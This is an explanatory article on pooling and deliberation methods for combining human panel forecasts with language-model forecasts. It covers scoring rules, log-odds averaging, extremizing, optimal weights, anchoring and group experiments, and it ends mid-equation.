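# Combining Human and Language Model Forecasts: Mechanical Pooling or Deliberation

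## What is combined and how

Hybrid forecasting combines forecasts made by people with forecasts made by machines. In recent years the machine has often been a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can search the news, reason in writing about what it finds and state a probability. There are two broad ways to combine the forecasts. In *mechanical pooling*, a rule fixed in advance, such as an average, combines forecasts that the people and the model made separately. In *deliberation*, forecasters see each other's numbers or reasons and may revise their forecasts before the final one is produced. The choice affects how accurate the final forecast is and whether the people still have a judgment of their own at the end.

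Suppose a panel of human forecasters puts the chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate by the end of March at 70%, and a language model puts it at 90%. Someone who needs a single number could average the two to get 80%, show the panel the model's forecast and let the members revise their own, or have the panel and the model discuss the question together. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) start from a similar case, with a market at 70% and a model at 55%. They argue that knowing which source is more accurate is not enough, because a weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes can still correct a stronger one.

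### Probabilities and how to score them

If the bank leaves its rate unchanged, that doesn't show the panel's 70% forecast was wrong, because events that a good forecaster puts at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten. Evaluators therefore use a scoring rule to score each forecast once the outcome is known, then average the scores over many questions.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised it for rain forecasts, hoping it would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its score runs from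 0 to 2 and is twice the usual modern figure for a yes-or-no question. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is again better, but log loss has no upper limit.

| Forecast | Brier score if the bank cuts | Brier score if it does not | Log loss if the bank cuts | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
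| Model, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Simple average, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The Brier score and log loss differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the model had forecast 99% and the bank had held its rate, the Brier score would have been 0.98 and the log loss 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score would barely change, but the log loss would rise to 6.9. Log loss is therefore more useful to anyone concerned mainly with a model's rare, confident errors.

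Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a die to show how a score can fail this test. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under a naive rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on the actual result, a forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80 on average and an honest one scores 0.72. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster does better. This matters for any combination of forecasts because a pool of insincere forecasts is hard to interpret.

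One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the bank cuts in eight out of ten situations like this one, the panel's 70% and the model's 90% both average a Brier score of 0.17, and the 80% compromise averages 0.16. If it cuts in nine out of ten, the model alone averages 0.09 and the compromise 0.10. Averaging the forecasts is a good bet when nobody knows which frequency is right, but it does not always score best.

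The panel's 70% already combines its members' forecasts. Panels and platforms often report the *crowd median*, the middle value of the ordered forecasts, because one outlying forecast of 2% barely shifts it. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A *prediction market* produces its number through trading. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) examines markets in which a contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of roughly 70%. Prices respond quickly to news. For example, the implied probability of a Federal Reserve rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell again after a strong employment report.

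### How a language model makes a forecast

A model that answers from memory knows only what was in its training text, so most serious systems search before they forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical design, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model work on the question separately. Each queries a news search service, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and finally writes out its reasoning and a probability. One copy may miss an important article and another may rely on the wrong historical frequency, so the system averages their forecasts. On one set of benchmark questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the ten, searches again to resolve them, and replaces the mean only if it has high confidence in its revision.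 This step improved the score to 0.1125. A statistical correction then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge and may give 60% where 85% would be right. Search seems to matter more than any other step. On 64 live market questions the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The newer *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained the searching itself by rewarding a model for its Brier score on resolved questions. The model came to search less often (2.25 attempts per question, down from 3.8), and its probabilities matched observed frequencies better.

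A model that searches for information on the central bank question may well find the market's current price, which would make its forecast partly a copy of the crowd's. To prevent this, Alur and colleagues left market prices out of the instructions and blocked the main prediction market sites. In tests on past questions, the answer itself can also reach the model, through a search result from after the forecast date or through training text that already contains the outcome. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

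### Five formats

To pool independent forecasts, the organisers ask each panel member to forecast alone and take the median, say 70%. The model forecasts without access to that figure and gives 90%. A formula then combines the two figures. The simplest of many, an equal average, gives 80%. The organisers have to choose the formula before they see the forecasts, because if they pick the weights afterwards, their own opinion about interest rates can influence the result.

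In the *advice format*, a person sees the model's forecast or talks with the model, then makes the final forecast alone. Psychologists call a version of this the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" makes an initial estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate (Schultze et al., 2015). The usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the revision covers. In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu's *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022), a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and ends at 155 has a weight of advice of 5/13, or 0.38. A panel member who moves from 70% to 75% after seeing the model's 90% has a weight of 0.25, which is typical, since averages across such studies commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3. People may give AI advice somewhat more weight than that. In the forecasting experiment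 in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the figure was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The researchers excluded cases where the advice was within five units of the first estimate, because small gaps make the ratio erratic. Weight of advice can be measured only if the person writes down a forecast before seeing the model's.

*Open discussion* is an ordinary meeting in which members argue, hear who holds which view, and end with a consensus, a vote or a fresh round of individual forecasts. The group considers the model's 90% forecast when somebody mentions it. In *The Delphi Method*, Norman Dalkey (1969) of the RAND Corporation wrote that in such meetings the people who talk most sway the group, though how much they talk has little to do with how much they know. He added that much of the talk serves personal or group interests instead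 of the problem, and that members feel pressure to conform.

RAND's remedy was the *Delphi method*, in which each participant answers a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator returns a summary of the numbers, and in many versions the reasons as well, and everyone answers again, for two or more rounds. The final result is a statistic, usually the median of the last round. A language model can join the panel as another anonymous member, so that its forecast appears in the summary without its name, or it can help the facilitator. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) combined a Google model with small panels of senior experts in a similar way, but to reach consensus on exercise training rather than to forecast events. Answers in a Delphi exercise nearly always converge. In the experiments that Dalkey (1968) summarised in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, a wide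 spread in the first round narrowed with each later one. This closer agreement may or may not mean greater accuracy.

In *AI-assisted discussion*, the group talks and an AI supplies facts, arguments or facilitation. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, tested it with groups of four or five baseball fans, who had four and a half minutes of text chat to predict a game. A language model read the latest messages and rated how badly the group needed information. The agent waited for a suitable pause, unless the need was urgent, then searched the web and posted a short message with its source, without giving an opinion on the result. Software estimated from the chat how strongly each person supported each answer and computed the group's forecast as a weighted average. For the central bank question,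 such an agent might post the latest inflation figure, but not a probability such as "90%".

| Format | What people see before their first forecast | What they see before the final number | Who or what sets the final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling of independent forecasts | The question and their own research | Nothing further | The formula |
| Advice format | Their own research, if the organisers ask for a first forecast; otherwise the model's forecast too | The model's number, and often its reasons | One person |
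| Open discussion | Their own research, unless talk starts at once | Everyone's views, with names | The group, by consensus or vote |
| Delphi method | The question and their own research | Anonymous summaries of numbers and often reasons | The median of the last round |
| AI-assisted discussion | Usually their own knowledge only | Colleagues' views and the AI's contributions | The group, or software that reads the chat |

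### Independence, anchoring and two different aims

An *independent forecast* is one that a forecaster makes before seeing any other forecast on the question. A market price is therefore not a pool of independent forecasts, because traders see the current price before they buy or sell. Metaculus hides the crowd median for an opening period on many tournament questions, because forecasters could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it.

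Forecasters who are independent in this procedural sense can still make the same mistakes. Two analysts who never speak but read the same misleading article will err together. *Error correlation* measures how strongly two forecasters' errors tend to go in the same direction on the same questions. It is 1 when the errors are perfectly aligned, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative, down to −1, when one forecaster tends to err high where the other errs low. Ten independent runs of one model still share its blind spots. Seeing another forecast tends to raise the correlation further. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing language models the market's or crowd's number first cut the improvement available from combining the two forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 in Brier score. Both gains are small, but most of the model's contribution came from a view the crowd did not already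 hold.

*Anchoring* happens when a number people have already seen pulls their own estimates toward it, even if the number is uninformative. Suppose a panel member who would have said 70% sees the model's forecast of 90%, thinks of reasons why it might be right, and comes down only to 82%. Another member makes the same move because the model had found a speech by the bank's governor that the panel had missed. The weight of advice is 0.6 in both cases, but only the second person learned something. Researchers need a record of the members' reasons or a great many resolved questions to tell the two cases apart.

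People may want humans involved in forecasting to get the most accurate final number, or to keep a human judgment as a check that helps someone notice when the model is wrong. Suppose pooling a panel's 70% with the model's 90% gives 80%, and a panel that saw the model's 90% at the outset also settles on 80%. The two forecasts will get the same score, but pooling keeps the panel's 70% on record beside the model's 90%, and a twenty-point gap is a reason to investigate. If the model mistook a newspaper's speculation for an official announcement, the panel that started from 90% may leave no record of doubt.

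Research on human oversight of machines suggests that this loss is real and easy to overlook. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. Recommendations did not make people better at telling right cases from wrong ones, but they changed how readily people said yes, which a measure of performance alone would have missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts older findings that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and that dermatologists grew less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. These tasks required yes-or-no verdicts under time pressure or in a clinic, and a forecaster with a week to think about interest rates may be less easily swayed.

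The two aims can also call for different amounts of human work. If the model became far more accurate than the panel, the best formula might give the panel almost no weight, which would be a reason to disband it if accuracy were the only aim. Someone who wants a check on the model would keep the panel forecasting, as long as its members were good enough to catch the model's errors.

With little effort, panel members can record their own forecasts before they see the model's, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as pre-commitment. If a panel writes down 70% and then sees the model's 90%, the 70% is both an independent forecast for a pool and a baseline for measuring the model's influence, at least within a single question. Pre-commitment protects less over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues, about software testing, that a person's independence from a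 machine erodes with exposure. Panel members who see the model's number after every question for a year may come to write first forecasts that are already close to it.

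## The theory of averaging and of influence

### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The obvious way to combine a panel's forecast of 70% with a model's forecast of 90% is to take the arithmetic mean, 80%. The main alternative is to average the *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33 and 90% to odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, 0.85 and 2.20. Their mean is 1.52, which converts back to a probability of about 82%.

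The two methods differ more when one forecaster is almost certain. If the model's forecast had been 99.9%, the arithmetic mean would be 85% and the log-odds mean 98%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example that favours the logarithmic method. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. Two people each look under a different bed, find nothing, and divide almost all their probability equally between the other two. The arithmetic mean gives the unchecked bed 50%, while the logarithmic method gives it about 95%. But this sensitivity to near-certainty is a weakness when the near-certain forecast is a mistake. If a model's forecast is 99.9% because it misread the question, the log-odds mean shifts too far toward that forecast.

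Log-odds are a natural scale for combining forecasts because, under Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that reflects how strongly it favours the event. Averaging two forecasters' log-odds therefore averages the strength of their evidence. If the two know different things, adding their evidence would make more sense.

### When to push the average outward

*Extremizing* is a compromise between averaging the evidence and adding it. It multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. A factor of 1.5 raises the log-odds mean of 82% to about 91%, higher than either original forecast.

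An example from Neyman shows how that can be right. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and two forecasters have each seen one flip land heads. Each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the best combined forecast is 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one, but the average is still 2/3.

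In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why the average forecasts of real crowds tend to be too close to 50%. People who know they are missing information sensibly make less extreme forecasts, and the average keeps this caution even though the crowd as a whole knows more than any member. If each person shrinks the log-odds to two-thirds of what the full evidence would support, multiplying them by a factor of 1.5 undoes the shrinkage. The limits of the probability scale also pull averages toward 50%. When the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upward by at most one point but downward by many, so random errors lower the mean. Taking the median largely avoids this second effect but does not correct for people's caution. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because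 the original judgments were far too extreme.

How far to push the average depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If their evidence is fully independent and they started from 50%, the right factor equals the number of forecasters. For the panel and the model, that means multiplying their odds, 2.33 and 9, to get 21, or about 95%. Evidence usually overlaps, so Neyman recommends much less. In tests on real forecasts that he cites, weights that summed to 2 did well regardless of the number of forecasters. That rule is cautious for a crowd of fifty, but for one panel and one model it is the same as treating their evidence as fully independent.

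The base rate, the frequency everyone knows before looking at the particular case, matters as well. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate rather than from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Suppose the central bank has cut rates at 80% of comparable meetings. Both forecasts already include that fact, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing the product once by the base-rate odds of 4 leaves odds of 5.25, or a probability of 84% instead of 95%.

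Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that evidence known to all the forecasters weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. In the coin example, suppose two forecasters have both seen the same two heads, and each has also seen a different flip land tails. Each forecasts 3/5. The four flips, two heads and two tails, support only 1/2, so the average should move toward 1/2. A panel and a model that have read the same news coverage could plausibly be in this situation.

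Still, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for a close relative of the log-odds mean, that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm whenever forecasters hold different amounts of information. This result does not justify large factors. A factor of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, turns 80% into 97%. Organisers should also check whether somebody has already extremized any of the forecasts. The correction that Alur and colleagues apply to their system's forecasts works in the same way, so extremizing a pool that contains a corrected forecast can apply part of the adjustment twice.

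### The best weight

Both means above gave the panel and the model equal weight. The best weight depends on how large each forecaster's errors are and how closely they move together. Assume that both are unbiased, so that their errors average zero. Let *h* be the typical size of the human's errors, *m* the typical size of the model's, and *r* the correlation between them. The sizes are root mean squares, which makes *h*² and *m*² the average squared errors. If the pool gives weight *w* to the human and 1 − *w* to the model, its error on each question is *w* times the human's error plus 1 − *w* times the model's. Squaring that and averaging over questions gives:

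squared error of the pool = *w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rhm*

As *w* changes, this traces a U-shaped curve. The bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero, is at:

best human weight = (*m*² − *rhm*) / (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*)

Suppose the human's typical error is 0.30 and the model's is 0.25. Alone, the human's forecast has a squared error of 0.09 and the model's has 0.0625. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the human a weight of 0.025 / 0.0775, or about 0.32. The table shows how this weight changes with the correlation.

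| Error correlation | Best human weight | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error of an equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.0369 | 0.0381 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.0544 | 0.0569 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.0591 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0623 | 0.0681 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0694 |

An equal average of the two forecasts beats the model alone until the correlation between their errors reaches 0.65, and at 0.8 it is clearly worse. At 0.83, which is the ratio of the model's error size to the human's, the human's forecast adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives the human's forecast a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast away from it. Organisers would normally set the weight to zero instead.

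The numerator of the formula is positive when the human tends to depart from the model in the direction opposite to the model's error. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) illustrates this with a program that predicts California house prices and simulated people whose estimates differ from the program's by a controlled amount in a controlled direction. When the people departed in the same direction as the program's errors, or in a direction unrelated to them, the best pool gave the people's estimates no weight. When they departed in the opposite direction but not far enough, the best pool gave the program's estimates no weight. Pooling beat both the people and the program only when the departures were in the opposite direction and large enough.

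A high correlation between two forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions does not prove that they share blind spots, because the randomness of the outcomes adds the same error to both. If an event had a real chance of 20% and then happened, two forecasters who said 20% were both off by 0.8, though neither made a mistake. Suppose this unavoidable error has a typical size of 0.35, and each forecaster adds an independent error of typical size 0.10. Their errors then correlate at 0.92, yet averaging the two forecasts still halves the avoidable part of the squared error, from 0.01 to 0.005. The unavoidable error does not affect the best weight either, because it cancels out of the formula.

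In practice, organisers must estimate *h*, *m* and *r* from past questions. With 100 unrelated resolved questions, the estimate of the best weight in this example would typically be off by about 0.08 at a correlation of 0.5 and by about 0.14 at a correlation of 0.8. Such errors are one reason for the *forecast combination puzzle*, the finding that in real applications simple averages repeatedly outperform more sophisticated weights, including the optimal weights that Bates and Granger published in 1969. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) traces the puzzle's name to the economists Stock and Watson. The errors often do little harm. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) examined 415 runs that combined two automated forecasters, and found that the best weight was hardest to estimate where the two were most alike, which was also where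 the choice of weight mattered least. A simpler rule that weighted each forecaster by the inverse of its recent error lowered the average error compared with an equal average. This rule is a reasonable default when one forecaster is clearly better, as the rows of the table for 0.8 and 0.83 suggest.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

There may be no past questions on which to test a newly released model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who faces this problem. The decision-maker knows how accurate the human forecasts are. They also know how closely the human's and the model's forecasts move together, because it is easy to collect many forecasts from a model and compare them with a person's. They do not know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth, which they could learn only by waiting for outcomes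 or running costly experiments. Byun and Wilder therefore look for a rule, the human forecast plus some multiple of the model's, that beats the human alone for every value of this unknown relationship that the decision-maker thinks possible.

By Proposition 3.7, a decision-maker who knew the relationship exactly could improve on the human's forecast with almost any information the model's forecast adds. Improvement is harder when the relationship is uncertain, but Proposition 3.4 gives two conditions that together guarantee it. The model's forecasts must have at least some known minimum positive relationship with the truth, and the human's and model's errors must not be positively correlated. If the human and model tend to err in opposite directions, the decision-maker can safely add a little of the model's forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. The proof assumes normally distributed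 errors, but Byun and Wilder extend the result to a broader class.

Proposition 3.6 deals with errors that do run in the same direction. Let *d* be the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth that the decision-maker thinks possible, and let *g* be the largest possible covariance between the human's and the model's errors. (Covariance is correlation before dividing by the sizes of the two quantities.) A safe rule that gives the model positive weight exists if and only if:

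*g* < *d* × (the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise)

If *d* is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the human's forecasts is noise, *g* must be below 0.2. For a better human forecaster, with 10% noise, *g* must be below 0.05. Adding a model of uncertain quality to a good forecaster is therefore safe only if the two share very little error. In their set-up, the condition reduces to the model's forecasts covarying more strongly with the truth than with the human's forecasts, even in the worst case, so a model that mostly repeats the human's forecasts fails. The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the margin by which the condition holds, so it is very small when the condition is barely met.

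Byun and Wilder ask whether a model can safely improve a person's performance, whereas the weights in the previous table concern whether a person could improve a model that was already the stronger forecaster. When human and model errors correlate positively and the model still helps, Byun and Wilder interpret this mainly as a sign that the human is weak, and as a step towards automation.

They then tested whether current models meet the condition. One test used GPT-5 with 181 questions and 7,383 expert forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions about markets, time series and world events. The other used 43 social science survey experiments from 2016 to 2022, in which people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect. They tried several sets of instructions meant to make the model's errors differ from the human ones, such as by asking it to predict the human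 error and correct for it, or to reason differently from a human explanation. One "contrarian" instruction asked for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative.

| Task and instruction | Human squared error | Human squared error after rescaling | Model squared error | Error correlation | Squared error of the safe combination |
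|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.96 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| Social science, ordinary | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0285 | 0.22 | 0.00510 |
| Social science, contrarian | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0351 | −0.34 | 0.00490 |

The human error of 0.514 on ForecastBench is hard to believe. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and choosing yes or no by coin flip with complete certainty would have scored about 0.5. To do worse, the experts would have had to be systematically wrong. Yet *ForecastBench* (2024) describes its experts as superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who supplied written reasons and details such as their search terms. The questions were not unusually tricky either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in two sets of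 200 ForecastBench questions, 11% to 14% of the market questions and 41% to 44% of the time-series questions resolved yes. Someone who knew only the overall frequency and answered 27% every time would have scored about 0.20.

The most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped yes and no at some point. Telling GPT-5 to be unreasonable cut its error by more than half, which makes sense if the scoring rewarded the wrong answer. A linear rescaling can undo a reversal, which would explain why the rescaled human error, 0.154, looks normal. The same mistake could have hidden a real benefit from combining the forecasts. In their simulations, Byun and Wilder's rule ignores any model whose forecasts seem to point the wrong way, and reversed outcomes would make a useful model look like that. The paper does not mention the problem, so this remains an inference.

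A reversal would not change the gap between the human and model forecasts, which is somewhat under 20 percentage points in the reported figures. With errors of ordinary size, that gap would still imply a correlation of nearly 0.9. Much of that correlation would come from the unpredictability of yes-or-no events, which affects all forecasters. The ForecastBench result therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-5 had nothing to add to the experts' forecasts. The social science result is more trustworthy, because its errors have plausible sizes and its outcomes are effect sizes. There the correlation was mild, and the combination improved on the rescaled human forecasts by about 3%, or 6% with the contrarian instruction.

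Weights learned on one subject may also fail on another. For the social science experiments, Byun and Wilder fitted weights on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. For studies of immigration attitudes, the squared error was 0.0029, against 0.0005 with weights fitted on that topic. For agenda-setting studies, the two errors were almost the same. Weights fitted to a team's interest rate forecasts therefore may not suit its election forecasts.

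### What anchoring does to the weights

These calculations treat the human forecast as independent of the model's. Suppose that a panel member who would have said 70% sees the model's 90% first and moves halfway, to 80%. The organisers, who do not know this, average the 80% with the model's 90% and publish 85%. They think the person's judgement has half the weight, but the person's original forecast has only a quarter, since 85% is a quarter of 70% plus three-quarters of 90%.

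The forecast can still improve. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, the squared error falls from 0.0569 to 0.0548 because the best human weight is 0.32, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.5. The next table gives the human's real weight and the error of the supposedly equal average for people who follow the model to different degrees.

| Weight of advice | Real human weight | Squared error, correlation 0 | Squared error, correlation 0.5 | Squared error, correlation 0.8 |
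|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the model) | 0.50 | 0.0381 | 0.0569 | 0.0681 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.0371 | 0.0546 | 0.0652 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0408 | 0.0548 | 0.0633 |
| 1 (adopts the model's number) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

A little anchoring helps in all three cases because the model is the better forecaster and an equal average gives the human too much weight. Moving halfway helps only if the correlation is above about 0.28. Anchoring here is a crude correction for badly chosen weights, and an organiser who knew the error sizes could correct them directly and keep the person's own forecast.

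If everyone always moved exactly halfway towards the model's forecast, the organisers could work backwards from 80% to the original 70%. But people differ in how far they move, and the same person may follow the model closely on one question and ignore it on the next. If half the panel ignores the model and half copies it, the average human weight is still a quarter, but the expected squared error at a correlation of 0.5 is 0.0597, compared with 0.0548 when everyone moves halfway. The organisers can't adjust for this variation unless people record their forecasts before seeing the model's.

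Anchoring also distorts the record that organisers would use to set future weights. When the person moves halfway to the model's forecast, their typical error falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the correlation between their errors and the model's rises from 0.5 to 0.84. The person now looks slightly better than the model, whose typical error is 0.25, although the improvement came from the model.

People who vary their response to the model's forecast might do so wisely, revising a lot when it contains useful information and hardly at all when it is badly wrong. A fixed formula cannot do this, and this ability is the best theoretical argument for showing people the forecast. The argument depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad, because varying the weight at random only adds error.

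A person who sees a confident forecast may also stop looking for evidence. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational decision-maker who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to acquire, and then acts. They judge the advice by the quality of the final action and leave out the effort it saves. When there are only two possible states of the world, advice never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the payoffs and for a broad family of information costs. With three states, it can make them worse. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, be severely ill, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Advice can convince the doctor that further tests aren't worthwhile, when without it the doctor would have ordered them and learned something valuable. Whenever harmful advice is possible, the advice can also be made steadily more informative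 in a way that first makes decisions worse and only later improves them.

By this reasoning, advice cannot harm a rational person who is forecasting whether the bank will cut, but it might harm one who is forecasting whether it will cut, hold or raise. The result for two states covers only that person's own decision, however, and assumes that they know how reliable the advice is. Organisers of a pool want the panel to supply information the model lacks. If the members see the model's forecast of 90% and decide not to read the bank's minutes, their own forecasts may be sensible, but the pool counts the model's evidence twice.

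### What discussion can add, and how it goes wrong

An average of 70% and 90% has to lie between them, and extremizing can only move it toward or away from 50% by a fixed formula. Discussion can move the forecast anywhere. Suppose the model says 90% because it has counted a meeting on 2 April as falling before the end of March, and one panel member knows that the bank has no meeting left in the period. Averaging carries the model's mistake into the final forecast, while a short conversation corrects it, and the forecast drops to a few per cent.

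Discussion can also combine facts that are inconclusive separately. Suppose the bank will cut if and only if inflation falls below 2% and a wavering committee member supports the cut, and that these are independent events, each with an even chance. The panel has learned that the committee member will support the cut, so it forecasts 50%. The model has reliable evidence that inflation will be below 2%, so it also forecasts 50%. Any average of the two is 50%, and extremizing does not change it. Once the panel and the model share their evidence, the cut is certain.

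In this case an exchange of numbers might be enough. If the panel had learned that the committee member opposed the cut, it would have said 0%, so anyone who knows how the panel reasons can infer its private fact from its 50%. This idea underlies a line of theory that starts from the mathematician Robert Aumann's agreement theorem (1976). As Neyman recounts, Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and keep telling each other their current estimates quickly come close to agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) turns the idea into a procedure for a person and a model. The model gives a prediction, the person agrees or gives feedback, the model revises, and they continue until they agree. The procedure provably yields predictions more accurate than either party's alone, if both parties' predictions are well calibrated in a specific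 sense. For example, when the model says 90% and the person answers 80%, the event should happen about 80% of the time.

Forecasters can agree without having shared all their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the digits differ. Whatever their digits, both forecast 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although the two digits together determine the outcome. Collina and colleagues also prove that exchanging predictions works under certain conditions. The main one is that whenever the combined information would help predict the outcome, at least one party's information must help a little on its own. Alice's and Bob's digits don't meet this condition because each is useless alone. When information is useful only in combination, participants must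 exchange facts and reasons as well as numbers.

Discussion goes wrong when people treat shared evidence as new. Suppose the panel's 70% rests entirely on a speech by the bank's governor, and the model's 90% rests on the same speech plus some inflation data. Someone who had all the evidence would say 90%. A person who treats the model's forecast as independent confirmation multiplies the odds and reaches about 95%. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare the harm it does with the benefit of the new information that the AI brings. AI assistance makes a person perform worse when the harm is greater.

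The outcome in their model depends on the overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, the person benefits from the AI even while neglecting the correlation. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse and a stronger one makes them better. At high overlap, assistance is never worthwhile, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. If people do not learn to use the AI better, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice at every level of overlap. Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it draws on the same pool of sources. A better model that draws on the same newspapers as the panel would therefore not reduce the overlap, but giving either the model or the panel private access to different sources would.

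Herding can make a group's forecast less accurate even when nobody misjudges the evidence. Suppose five panel members have unrelated errors of typical size 0.30, so that their average has a squared error of 0.018. If the first person to speak gives a number and the other four each move halfway towards it, the first speaker's weight in the average rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the squared error doubles to 0.036. The members' final numbers are also closer together, so the group looks more certain although it is less accurate. If the first number comes from a language model that the whole panel consults, its error enters every member's forecast and averaging cannot remove it.

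Discussion adds information when participants hold different facts or can spot each other's mistakes, and when they explain their reasons well enough to show which evidence they have already counted. If they exchange only numbers and know roughly the same things, applying a formula to their separate forecasts loses little and avoids herding. Where discussion has worked well, organisers should not extremize the final average, because the members now share their evidence and extremizing would count it again.

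## Experiments with human groups

Theory doesn't settle whether real groups share enough useful information to make up for herding. Psychologists have tested this on people for decades, and researchers base much of what they expect of AI in a forecasting group on the results. Most of the experiments use questions about facts that participants are unlikely to know exactly, such as the length of a border, because experimenters can score the answers immediately. Far fewer use forecasts of real events. The experimenters disagree partly because some score the members of a group and others score the group's average.

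### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of 12. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students learned nothing about one another's answers on two questions, saw the group's average after every round on two others, and saw everybody's estimates on the remaining two. They never talked, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

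When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, and the students' confidence rose more than that of students who had worked without feedback.

The students were still better off as individuals. For any group:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of the members' estimates

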